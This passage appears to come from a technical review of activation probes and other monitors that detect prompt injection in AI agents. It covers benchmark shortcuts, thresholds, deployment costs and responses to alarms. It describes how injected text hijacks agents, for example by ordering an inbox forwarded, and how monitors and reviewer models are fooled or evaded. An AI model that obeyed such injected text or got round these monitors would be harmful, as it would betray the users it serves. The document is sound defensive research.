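The standard probes flagged most of the clean twins, which contain nothing suspicious. They did detect part of the injection, since their median AUROC for attacks against clean twins was 0.87 in seen applications and 0.90 in new ones. The attack usually scored higher than its twin, but both usually scored above 0.5. The seven statistics had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.75 on the same comparison.

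A few hard cases mixed into the usual test would not have revealed the problem. The AUROC over a mixed pool of negatives is a weighted average,

A_pool = Σ_k s_k A_k

where s_k is the share of negatives of type k and A_k is the AUROC against that type alone. If 95% of the negatives were easy moments with an AUROC of 0.99 and 5% were clean twins with an AUROC of 0.87, the pool would still give 0.984.

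### Training with matched negatives

Kale and Vishwanath then added matched negatives to the training data. For every attack that used the formatted block, they added its clean twin and a look-alike, with different notices from those in the test. They also added the remaining clean runs and, as positive examples, the attacker's requests in plain text, so that formatting alone would not predict the label. The pairs came from 445 to 584 attacks per model, a small addition to more than 17,000 standard examples.

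The matched probes also used a different classifier, a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. When trained on the standard data, this classifier still flagged 59% of clean twins and 95% of look-alikes in seen applications, so most of the improvement came from the change in training data.

Adding clean twins and adding look-alikes corrected different errors. With the layer held fixed, adding only the twins reduced alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of clean moments from other points in the conversation reduced them only to 45%. Adding only look-alikes reduced alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12%, but the probe still flagged 37% of the twins.

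The correction for formatting only partly worked on other formats. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices behind a "TODO:" label or a fake system-message header, the matched probes flagged a median 49% of the notices in seen applications. In the training data, these formats appeared only in attacks. AgentDojo also reuses the attacker's bank account and email address within an application, so some of the detection in seen applications may depend on recognising those strings.

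### New applications and the choice of threshold

To see how the probes handle new applications, the researchers trained them on two of AgentDojo's four environments and tested them on the other two. False alarms stayed low, but the matched probes flagged only 58% of plain-text attacks at the default threshold of 0.5. They were still better than the standard probes at scoring these attacks above their clean twins, with a median AUROC of 0.85 against 0.78. Their scores were lower overall in an unfamiliar application, so the default threshold was too high.

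Results also varied by model. With thresholds set to flag 5% of clean twins, matched data raised the share of attacks caught from 30% to 82% for Gemma-4-31B and from 78% to 96% for Qwen3-8B. The share stayed at 91% for gpt-oss-20b and fell slightly for two Nemotron models. For Qwen3.5-9B, both probes caught few attacks (23% and 31%).

An operator cannot choose a threshold with labels from the test, so Kale and Vishwanath also tried two practical rules. One sets the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, and the other does the same with the guarded application's own traffic. These are the median shares of successful attacks that each probe flagged:

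| Threshold | Standard, seen | Matched, seen | Standard, new | Matched, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (0.5) | 100% | 99% | 100% | 88% |
| 1% of training applications' traffic | 79% | 95% | 80% | 82% |
| 1% of the application's own traffic | 86% | 94% | 87% | 74% |

In new applications, the standard probe did better than the matched one when the threshold was set using the application's own traffic. A threshold that flags only 1% of normal outputs excludes most clean twins, but most successful attacks still score above it. A strict threshold therefore removes much of the harm from the position shortcut without retraining.

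It is less effective against look-alikes. With the threshold from the training applications, the standard probes still flagged a median 22% of look-alikes in seen applications and 52% in new ones, compared with 2% and 12% for the matched probes. Matched data would therefore still help an operator whose users receive many formatted notices, because every false alarm triggers a second check.

The thresholds meant to flag 1% of normal outputs were also unreliable. On different tasks in the training applications, the matched probe for one Nemotron model flagged 11%. The comparison of the probes on successful attacks is imprecise because each model had only 48 to 163 such attacks in seen applications. With the training-application threshold, the matched probe clearly outperformed the standard one for three of the six models.

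### A classifier that reads only the words

Matched data can also improve a filter that has no access to hidden states. Kale and Vishwanath trained a logistic regression on counts of words and word pairs in the latest tool output, giving less weight to common words. With matched data, it had an AUROC of 0.99 against clean twins in both seen and new applications, compared with 0.98 and 0.92 for the matched probes. In seen applications, the text classifier flagged only 8% of twins and 4% of look-alikes.

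It was weaker on plain-text attacks, with an AUROC of 0.78 in new applications, and its threshold did not transfer. With the threshold from the training applications, it flagged 38% of successful attacks in new applications, while the matched probe flagged 82%. With a threshold from the new application's own traffic, it flagged 87%, while the matched probe flagged 74%.

A text classifier trained on the standard data did even better with that last threshold, flagging 99%. This is probably because the formatted block's wording is nearly the same in every application, so a classifier can recognise the block without understanding the request. Real attackers have no reason to repeat that wording. Even so, the result weakens the case for reading hidden states on this benchmark. The probe's advantages were that it did better on plain-text attacks, its threshold transferred better, and it reused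 computation the agent performs anyway.

### Gibberish in a banner

In an earlier study, *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined an agent that reads web pages as screenshots. They trained a linear probe on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes images and text. They replayed 80 recorded browsing sessions and inserted malicious instructions into a visible banner, the page's underlying text, or a tool's output. The probe separated steps with a malicious banner from clean steps with an AUROC of 0.998.

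The researchers then changed only the contents of the banner, keeping its position, font and colour, and scored the new screenshots with the same probe:

| Contents of the banner | AUROC against clean steps | AUROC of the malicious banner against it |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish of the same length | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| A harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| No text, only a coloured rectangle | 0.691 | 0.990 |

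The probe did not distinguish malicious banners from gibberish, so the 0.998 is not evidence that it detected malicious meaning. It responded to something about the presence of banner text. The gibberish kept the attack's punctuation and mix of capital letters, so the probe may have responded to those features. With 20 test sessions, the 95% interval for the gibberish comparison is 0.33 to 0.65. The 0.718 is consistent with some sensitivity to meaning, but the study used only five harmless instructions.

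For injections in page text and tool outputs, the probe reached only 0.705 and 0.771, while a classifier that used four numbers as input scored 1.000. One of those numbers was the difference in length between the prompt and the clean version of the same step. This difference is zero for every clean step and positive for every injected one, so the perfect score follows from how Li and colleagues built the pairs. A live monitor would have no clean version to compare with. A more informative check compared the attack with harmless text of roughly the same length, and the probe tended to score the harmless text higher.

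### Do larger training sets solve the problem?

Dong and colleagues replied that 80 sessions are very few. With 107,520 features and 48 training sessions, Li and colleagues' probe could easily have fit chance patterns in its data. Dong and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3-8B exposure probes on larger and larger training sets and measured the gap between AUROC on the training data and AUROC on their strictest held-out test. With little data, the training score rose quickly while the held-out score lagged. The gap narrowed as the training set grew, which they took as a sign that the probe relied less on shortcuts.

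This answers the concern about overfitting, but a shortcut that works equally well on the training and held-out data produces no gap. The seven-number classifier lost only a few points between seen and new applications, although it could not detect an injection at all. Kale and Vishwanath's standard probes also had thousands of training examples and still flagged most clean twins. If two properties always occur together in the training data, separating them requires examples with only one of the two rather than more of the same data, and a few hundred can be enough.

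### Holding out whole datasets

Shortcuts can also come from combining data from many sources. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes on 105,000 examples from 18 datasets to recognise malicious prompts. The examples included injections, harmful requests, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) and ordinary text. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones, so a probe could often get the label right by identifying which dataset a prompt came from. A separate classifier trained to identify the source dataset from Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states was right 89% of the time.

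In ordinary cross-validation, examples from every dataset appear in both training and test data. The Llama probe's AUROC was 0.996 under this procedure, but it fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time and pooled the results. Across four models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points.

The change can be much larger on a single source. The probe correctly passed 99.2% of the harmless emails in the test from the Enron collection of company emails when training included other messages from that collection, but 82.6% when training left it out. These rates equal 8 and 174 false alarms per thousand emails, though the samples differed. Results for a held-out dataset also depended on the model. With InjecAgent held out, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of its attacks, while the probe for the small Qwen3.5-2B caught none.

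Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight and removing the directions that best identify the dataset. None closed the gap. Removing those directions raised accuracy by 21 points on one collection of email attacks but lowered it by 34 points on InjecAgent. The directions that identify a dataset evidently overlap with those that help detect attacks.

The Llama probe's ordinary test score greatly overstated its ability, but the probe was still more useful than two text classifiers tested on this collection. On held-out datasets, it caught 67% of indirect injections and flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts. ProtectAI's detector caught 8% of indirect injections and flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts. The other classifier caught almost every attack but flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

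### Asking the model to classify its input

Prompted probing changes what the probe reads, rather than the labels it is trained on. The software adds a short instruction after the user's message, such as a request to begin the reply by classifying the input as malicious or benign. It reads the hidden state at the end of that instruction, then removes the instruction before the model replies. David and Fomin (2026) tested this on three models in *Prompted to Discriminate*, again holding out whole datasets.

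The instruction improved the average AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B by 3 to 4 percentage points, and by less than one point on Qwen3.5-9B, whose AUROC was already high. Naming the categories "A" and "B" worked about as well for ranking as naming them "malicious" and "benign", so the request to classify mattered more than the criterion.

The criterion affected recall at a false-positive rate of 1%. With the meaningful labels, average recall over nine datasets rose from 31% to 51% for Llama, from 18% to 42% for Gemma, and from 30% to 35% for Qwen. With the labels "A" and "B", Llama's recall fell to 23%. Even with the meaningful labels, the probes missed 49% to 65% of attacks on average, although their AUROCs were well above 0.9. David and Fomin used chat messages, and it is unknown whether the gain extends to tool outputs.

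Adding an instruction after the input cannot improve a role probe that reads the tokens of a tool output, because later text does not change the hidden states of earlier tokens. It could help only a probe that reads the end of the prompt.

### Which faults could affect role probes?

The way researchers train role probes rules out several of these shortcuts. Ye and colleagues put the same passage in all five tags at the same positions, so position, length and wording cannot predict the label. Edelman and colleagues use random conversations, which vary more, but they draw turn lengths and tokens from the same distributions for every role. Neither training set contains an injection, so the probes cannot memorise AgentDojo's formatted block or the attacker's account, or learn to tell datasets of harmless prompts from datasets of malicious ones. The test by Edelman and colleagues is stricter than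 Fomin's in one respect, because all the test conversations came from sources unlike the training data.

In the random conversations, a tool output still always follows a tool call, and the probe could learn to rely on this. That shortcut would raise Toolness throughout a real tool output, including any fake user message inside it, so it would cause missed attacks more than false alarms. The recall of over 99% suggests that the shortcut is not a serious problem on the attacks in that test.

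Even with the text held constant, a probe's direction can also depend on the training set-up. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examined probes for whether a model registers that it is being tested. It placed identical tasks inside different announcements of a test or of ordinary use. Two directions built from the same pair of announcements but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged only 0.37. Similar variation might explain why role probes trained on conversations detect attacks much better than those trained on single messages, but nobody has compared their directions in this way.

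False alarms on harmless text are a larger concern, because role probes still respond to style and are not trained to recognize malice. A harmless request might therefore score as high as an injected command in similar words, so "Please bring your laptop" in an email could raise an alarm. A harmless message that claims to come from the user and carries the user's signature seems even more likely to raise one.

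Edelman and colleagues' clean test runs come close to a test with clean twins, since they include AgentDojo and the same simulated environments as the attacks. The probe raised no false alarms on them, which is good evidence that it does not simply respond to the point in the conversation. However, the researchers do not describe any look-alikes or harmless instructions among the clean runs.

They also report no baseline that uses only text or length. Their score tends to rise with the length of a tool output, and an injection makes the output longer, though length alone is unlikely to produce near-perfect separation. A text classifier might come closer, because many of the attacks contain imitation chat markers, which rarely occur in ordinary tool outputs. Running one on the same test would show how much the hidden states improve detection.

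Gupta and Tembey used harmless controls in the same prompt format as their attacks, including a request to a web service and an extract from Jordanian labour law. These controls may not have matched the attacks' instruction-like wording, and the probe measured Systemness, so its modest scores are weak evidence of how well Userness or Toolness would distinguish attacks from harmless text that resembles them.

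Detection scores may also fall when attackers know about the monitor. Exposure probes held up in two limited tests by Dong and colleagues, but Wen and colleagues roughly halved a single-layer classifier's recall by optimising directly against it. Neither study tested role probes.

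## What does filtering before generation cost, and what should an alarm do?

Running a probe takes little compute, but responding to an alarm can delay the agent, discard useful text or end a task. Most of what an agent reads is harmless, so even a small false-positive rate can make false alarms the biggest drawback of filtering.

### How many alarms are real?

Suppose an agent service processes one million tool outputs and 1% of them contain an attack. A probe with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1% catches 9,500 attacks and raises 9,900 false alarms, so about half of its alarms are real. If only one output in 10,000 contains an attack, the same probe catches 95 attacks and still raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real.

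If π is the share of outputs with an attack, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

With a recall of 95%, this gives:

| False-positive rate | Real alarms, 1 attack in 100 | Real alarms, 1 attack in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 49% |

When attacks are rare, better recall barely increases the share of alarms that are real. With one attack in 10,000 and a false-positive rate of 1%, perfect recall would raise that share only from 0.94% to 0.99%.

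How common attacks are depends on what the agent reads. Kale and Vishwanath assume a rate of 1% in their cost estimates. They describe this as close to an estimate for résumés but higher than estimates for web pages. The mismatch detector raised no false alarms in its test, but the test was too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of 0.14%. If that rate applied to each tool output, and one output in 10,000 contained an attack, about 7% of the detector's alarms would be real.

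### The cost of second checks

When a probe serves as a first filter, a false alarm costs one second check. Kale and Vishwanath estimated how many checks their probes would trigger per million tool outputs, in applications that appeared in training:

| Threshold | Checks, standard probe | Checks, matched probe |
|---|---|---|
| Default (0.5) | 315,000 | 74,000 |
| 1% of training applications' traffic | 20,000 | 21,000 |

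At one second per check, the default threshold requires about 88 hours of checking with the standard probe and 21 hours with the matched one. The stricter threshold requires less than six hours with either, though the matched probe catches more of the successful attacks. Matched training data therefore avoids many checks at the default threshold, but setting the threshold on normal traffic avoids most of them even with the standard probe.

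Real traffic may cause more false alarms, because real inboxes contain many requests addressed to human readers and AgentDojo's clean data contains few. If half of all normal outputs contained a harmless instruction, the stricter threshold would trigger 82,000 checks with the standard probe and 73,000 with the matched one. Kale and Vishwanath projected these figures from the probes' alarm rates on their test sentences, not from live traffic.

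For an agent that reads twenty tool outputs in one task, a 2% alarm rate makes users wait an average of 0.4 seconds longer per task, and about a third of tasks include at least one check. The standard probe's default threshold would add more than six seconds to the average task.

The estimates also assume that the second check catches every attack it receives. If the first filter and the second check each caught 95% of the attacks they received, the system would catch about 90% overall. The second check would still reduce false alarms. If it wrongly confirmed 1% of them, the 9,900 in the earlier example would fall to 99. That 1% rate is probably optimistic, because a harmless text that the probe flags may also be hard for another model to classify.

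A cascade can save more by letting the probe decide the clear cases. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds for detecting cyberattack requests. The system accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends only those in between to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as that model, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. For injections, an operator could safely use the upper threshold only if nearly all alarms above it were real, which is difficult to achieve when attacks are rare.

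### Running a probe in a live service

A probe reuses hidden states that the model computes anyway, but the operator needs access to them. A company that uses a closed model through an API does not have this access. Even with an open model, standard serving software does not expose hidden states to outside code. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library for exposing them, written at the company Wrynx.

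The main difficulty is that a serving engine handles many users at once. In vLLM, a widely used engine, one pass through the model may combine part of one user's prompt with single new tokens for several others. All their hidden states are stored in one table. The order of its rows changes at every step, so the library works out each time which request and token position each row belongs to. An error could apply one user's alarm to another user's agent.

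The code must also read the same vector that the probe learned from. For Llama-type models, vLLM postpones an addition at the end of each layer and returns two tensors. A program that takes only the first gets the MLP's output instead of the full hidden state, and the probe would still produce plausible but meaningless numbers. Khatri tests for this error by comparing the captured states with those from another engine.

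*Undercurrent* would need changes to run a role probe efficiently. It can select a single prompt token, which suits an exposure probe, or a run of generated tokens, but it can't select a run of prompt tokens, such as a whole tool output. It also copies each selected state to the computer's main memory. For a hypothetical model with 60 layers and 5,000 four-byte entries per hidden state, reading every layer of a 5,000-token page would copy 6 gigabytes.

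A linear probe can avoid this copying, even when it reads all layers, because its score is a sum over layers:

z = Σ_ℓ **w**_ℓ · **h**_ℓ + b

The GPU can compute each layer's term as soon as that layer's hidden state exists and keep only the running total, which is one number per token for each role the probe scores.

Monitoring slows generation more than the probe's arithmetic alone would. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe with about 350,000 parameters on Beam, Reflection AI's 501-billion-parameter model. The probe scored every token, and the server withheld each generated token until it was scored. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing one of the model's four GPUs, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own GPU reduced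 the loss to 0.6%, but with five GPUs instead of four, output per GPU was about 20% lower than without monitoring.

Khatri measured *Undercurrent* only with GPT-2 on a laptop processor, where any slowdown was too small to distinguish from normal variation. On a GPU, each step is much shorter, so the same probe would take up a larger share of it.

### What a model update changes

A probe's weights fit one model's hidden states. When a developer retrains the model, the probe's direction may no longer represent the same thing, and a different layer may work best. Khatri warns that probes can also lose accuracy when the prompt template or the type of text changes. The safest course is to retrain the probe, choose its layer again and set a new threshold.

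Developers can easily make training data for a role probe on a new model by generating random conversations in its chat template. They still have to set the threshold on clean outputs and measure recall on attacks that fool the new model. Attacks saved from an older model may not help much, because if the new model resists them, there is no role confusion for the probe to detect.

Injection probes need more data. Kale and Vishwanath collected about 23,000 agent runs for each of six models, and the runs and hidden states took about 170 GPU-hours in total. Predicting whether a model will obey an injection also requires new labels when the model changes, because the new model may ignore injections that the old one followed.

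*Undercurrent* relies on undocumented parts of vLLM and supports only one minor version, so a vLLM update can require new code even if the model stays the same.

### Monitors at AI companies

Anthropic already uses probes against prompt injection in many of its products. Its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's safety tests, describes probes that screen tool results before the model can respond to them and raise an alarm if the text resembles an injected instruction. Kale and Vishwanath cite Anthropic's September card for Claude Opus 5.5 for the same practice.

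Anthropic tested the probes with Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 scenarios in which the model operated a graphical interface. These are some of the attack success rates:

| Model | Setting | No safeguards | With probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, no extended thinking | Coding | 17.44% | 4.11% |
| Opus 4.8, extended thinking | Coding | 7.03% | 2.09% |
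| Opus 5, extended thinking | Coding | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Mythos 5, extended thinking | Coding | 0.45% | 0.41% |
| Opus 4.8, extended thinking | Graphical interface | 7.14% | 5.11% |
| Opus 5, extended thinking | Graphical interface | 0.54% | 0.25% |

The probes cut the attack success rate by about 70% or more for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in coding, but by only 28% for Opus 4.8 in the graphical interface. The improvement between model versions was larger than the effect of the probes. The successful attacks on Opus 5 in the graphical interface all came from one scenario, so that result is weak evidence. The card's section on prompt injection does not report how often the probes flag harmless content, so we can't judge how much they would disrupt normal use.

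Some Anthropic products also have an auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. In 129 browser environments, the probes and this classifier together reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 with extended thinking from 31.5% to 0.08%, and against Opus 5 from 3.70% to zero. The test did not measure either safeguard alone, so it does not show how much the probes contributed.

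Other published monitors detect misuse by the user. Google's probes for Gemini detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Alfano and colleagues' probe detects both harmful requests and harmful assistance. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses probes with a larger classifier to catch jailbreaks. These systems show that probes can run at scale, but their accuracy results don't apply to injections, because they detect dangerous content regardless of who wrote it and an injection monitor has to flag instructions based on their source.

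Refusing the request is reasonable in a misuse case, where the user may be the attacker, but in an indirect injection the user is the victim and still needs the original task done.

None of these companies describes a deployed monitor that reads the perceived speaker. Anthropic does not explain which internal signals its injection probes use, so they may respond partly to role confusion. But Anthropic describes their target as text that looks like an injected instruction, which is closer to what an exposure probe or PIShield detects.

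### Stopping the agent

Stopping the run is the simplest response and the only one *Undercurrent* offers. It prevents any further harm from the flagged text but abandons the user's task. An attacker can exploit this by sending emails designed to set off the monitor, so that the agent fails whenever it opens the inbox. The operator must also decide whether requests should continue unprotected or be aborted if the probe crashes or takes too long. Aborting them makes the agent unavailable whenever the probe fails.

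Many of the injections that trigger a stop would have failed anyway. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, tried to stop only the attacks that the model would obey. Their method computes each attention head's share of attention on the instruction, much as Attention Tracker does, and feeds the values to two linear probes. One estimates the probability that an injection is present, p_exist, and the other the probability that the model will follow it, p_breach. The system rejects an input only if

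p_exist > τ_p and p_breach > τ_b

where τ_p and τ_b are separate thresholds. The researchers trained the breach probe only on attacks, after running the model once on each to see whether it obeyed.

They tested six instruction templates with 500 attacks each on Qwen3-8B, which had to classify the sentiment of a text. Using the existence probe alone, the system rejected every attack, including all those the model would have resisted. With both probes, the results were:

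| Template | Attacks the model resisted | Of these, rejected anyway | Attacks the model obeyed | Of these, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 322 | 12.4% | 178 | 8 |
| L1 | 235 | 8.9% | 265 | 19 |
| L2 | 457 | 9.2% | 43 | 9 |
| L3 | 450 | 6.2% | 50 | 6 |
| L4 | 500 | 0.2% | 0 | 0 |
| L5 | 500 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The second probe avoided most of the needless rejections. Qin and colleagues report the missed attacks as a share of all 500, which gives at most 3.8%. The misses are a larger share of the attacks that the model obeyed, such as 9 of 43 (21%) with template L2. The overall rate for L2 stayed low mainly because the model resisted most attacks by itself.

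Whether this is acceptable depends on what a successful attack can do. In a simple calculation, if p is the chance that the model obeys, H the cost of a hijack and B the cost of stopping the task, stopping is worthwhile when

p > B / H

If an attack would only produce a wrong sentiment label, H may be ten times B, and the system should stop when p exceeds 10%. If the attack could empty a bank account, H might be 10,000 times B, and the system should stop when p exceeds 0.01%. A probe that misses one in five successful attacks cannot reliably identify inputs whose risk is below 0.01%.

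BASIS also needs attention weights, which are not among the four kinds of data that *Undercurrent* captures. The BASIS tests covered sentiment classification, translation, summarisation and reading comprehension, where the model gives one reply. An agent is harder to protect this way because if the system lets an injection through when the model seems likely to resist it, the injection stays in the context and could still influence a later step.

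### Removing the passage

A role probe scores every token, so software could delete the suspicious passage and let the agent continue with the rest. The user would still get a summary of Bob's proposal to meet at ten, without his order to forward the emails.

Finding where an attack starts and ends is difficult. The parts that imitate a tool can score low, as in Edelman and colleagues' example, so deleting only high-scoring tokens would leave some of the attacker's text behind. The software must also reprocess everything after the deleted passage, because the hidden states of later tokens already contain information from it.

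A false alarm silently changes the document, which matters most when the task is to preserve text, as in translation or editing. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures such losses. In one example, the model must list every university mentioned in a document, including in a question added to the text, "What state is Stanford University in?" If the model answers the question, it writes "California". If it treats the question as data, it includes Stanford in the list, and if it ignores the question, it leaves Stanford out.

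Ordinary attack tests count the last two outcomes as equally safe. Hermon and colleagues define security as the share of cases in which the model does not answer the question, and fidelity as the share in which it does not ignore the text. Llama 3.3 70B scored 47.8% on security and 96.5% on fidelity. Training it with SecAlign, a defence against injections, raised security to 99.3% but lowered fidelity to 71.0%. None of the 48 configurations scored well on both.

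These results concern models and trained defences, not probes that delete text, but deleting every flagged passage would guarantee that the agent ignores its content. Kale and Vishwanath's matched probe flagged 15% of harmless instructions in new applications at the default threshold. At that rate, a translation service that deleted flagged text would omit about one in seven harmless instructions from its translations. Deletion is therefore better suited to tasks that need only a few facts from a page, and the agent should tell the user when text has been removed.

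### Asking another model or the user

A second check keeps the original text while another model reviews it. The reviewer can also use information the probe lacks, such as whether the user asked the agent to follow instructions in the file. However, a reviewer that reads the injected text can be manipulated by it too. When Edelman and colleagues asked models to identify who had written a message, an order to deny the truth defeated most of the checks. A reviewer that uses a different model, has no tools and answers a narrow question should be harder to manipulate.

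Users know best whether they intended an action, but they would soon learn to click through frequent warnings. With one attack in 10,000 outputs and a false-positive rate of 1%, they would see about 106 warnings for each real attack. Software can interrupt them less often by asking only when the agent has read flagged text and then proposes a risky action. The question should describe the action, for example "Forward the entire inbox to this address?", because users can judge that more easily than a warning about a suspicious email. The software therefore has to wait until the model has written its tool call before asking.

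### Prompting the model to reason about the risk

Dong and colleagues use an alarm to change the agent's reasoning about its next step. Their method, Action-Guiding Reasoning Intervention (AGRI), reads an exposure probe during prefill. If the score exceeds 0.5, the software begins the model's reasoning with a short passage about resisting injected instructions, and the model continues from there. The intervention stays active for the next three assistant turns in case the injection has a delayed effect.

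They tested it on eight of the hardest AgentDojo settings, with 3,408 attack trials and 291 clean runs per model and method. One comparison added the reasoning passage at every turn, without a probe. Another added a simple safety reminder to every tool result. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed:

| Model | No defence | Reminder | Reasoning at every turn | Reasoning after an alarm |
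|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% / 65.6% | 18.2% / 68.0% | 3.6% / 54.3% | 2.9% / 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% / 93.8% | 7.6% / 90.7% | 2.7% / 82.6% | 3.0% / 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% / 92.4% | 0.1% / 89.0% | 0% / 82.4% | 0% / 89.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 44.0% / 70.6% | 15.0% / 66.3% | 7.0% / 56.0% | 7.0% / 66.8% |

On Qwen3.5-27B, the method stopped every attack, while the completion rate for ordinary tasks fell by 2.7 percentage points, or about eight of the 291 runs. A difference this small could be chance. Reasoning about injections at every turn, without the probe, stopped about as many attacks but lowered the completion rate by 10 points, which is less likely to be chance. The probe's main contribution was therefore to reduce the drop in ordinary task completion.

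On Qwen3.5-27B, the simple reminder did almost as well as the probe and needs no access to hidden states, so building a probe for this purpose alone would be hard to justify. A probe is easier to justify for Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, where far more attacks succeeded despite the reminder.

This response suits an imperfect detector because a false alarm only makes the model think briefly about a risk that isn't there. It also keeps the full text. Hermon and colleagues found that high reasoning settings raised average security by 12.6 points while fidelity fell by only 0.9, although they used general reasoning rather than a passage about injections. However, the model under attack still makes the final decision. On gpt-oss-20b, 7% of attacks still succeeded, so a separate check on risky actions remains useful.

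A role probe could trigger the same intervention and also identify the passage, so that the added reasoning can specify which text came from a tool. Dong and colleagues' results do not show whether this would work better than a general warning.

### Monitoring before and during generation

Reading the probe before generation lets the software act before the model writes anything. This matters when the output itself can do harm, for example when a chatbot streams private data to a web page. It also saves the compute needed to generate a reply that the system would discard.

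A monitor has more time to catch an attack on an agent. An email, for example, goes out only when the application runs the finished tool call, so the monitor can wait for the model's reasoning and the complete call and still prevent the harm. A slow probe could run while the model writes, if the application waits for its result before running the call. In *Undercurrent*, a probe outside the main path doesn't delay generation, but by default it discards data when it falls behind, so a safety monitor would miss the attack if it discarded the injected tokens.

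The best time to check for an injection depends on whether the goal is to detect that the model has read one or that it is obeying one. Dong and colleagues found that the exposure signal was strongest near where the assistant's reply begins. It could persist through the reasoning but weakened after the model had written a tool call, so waiting makes exposure harder to detect. Jia and colleagues found that reasoning agents often settle on an action only as they reason. To detect obedience, a later monitor can read that reasoning and the action itself.

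Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks that had got Beam to help with harmful cyber tasks. The success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56% when they counted an attack as blocked if their probe flagged it by the end of the reply. Most alarms came before the model began its answer. These attacks were requests for misuse, where the danger is often clear from the prompt. When an injection looks like an ordinary request, more of the evidence may be in the action the model takes.

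Later monitoring helps only if it uses different evidence. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, Mitra (2026) argues that a defence which compares a hidden state with a harmless reference will miss any attack whose state falls within that reference, and that repeating the comparison at every token does not solve this. In a November 2026 revision, Mitra acknowledges that code errors invalidate the paper's experiments, but the argument does not depend on them and also applies to role probes. If a model represents an injected command as tool output and obeys it anyway, probing the same tokens again will not reveal the attack. A classifier that examines the proposed tool call might, because sending the whole inbox to a stranger looks dangerous regardless of how the model represents the speaker.
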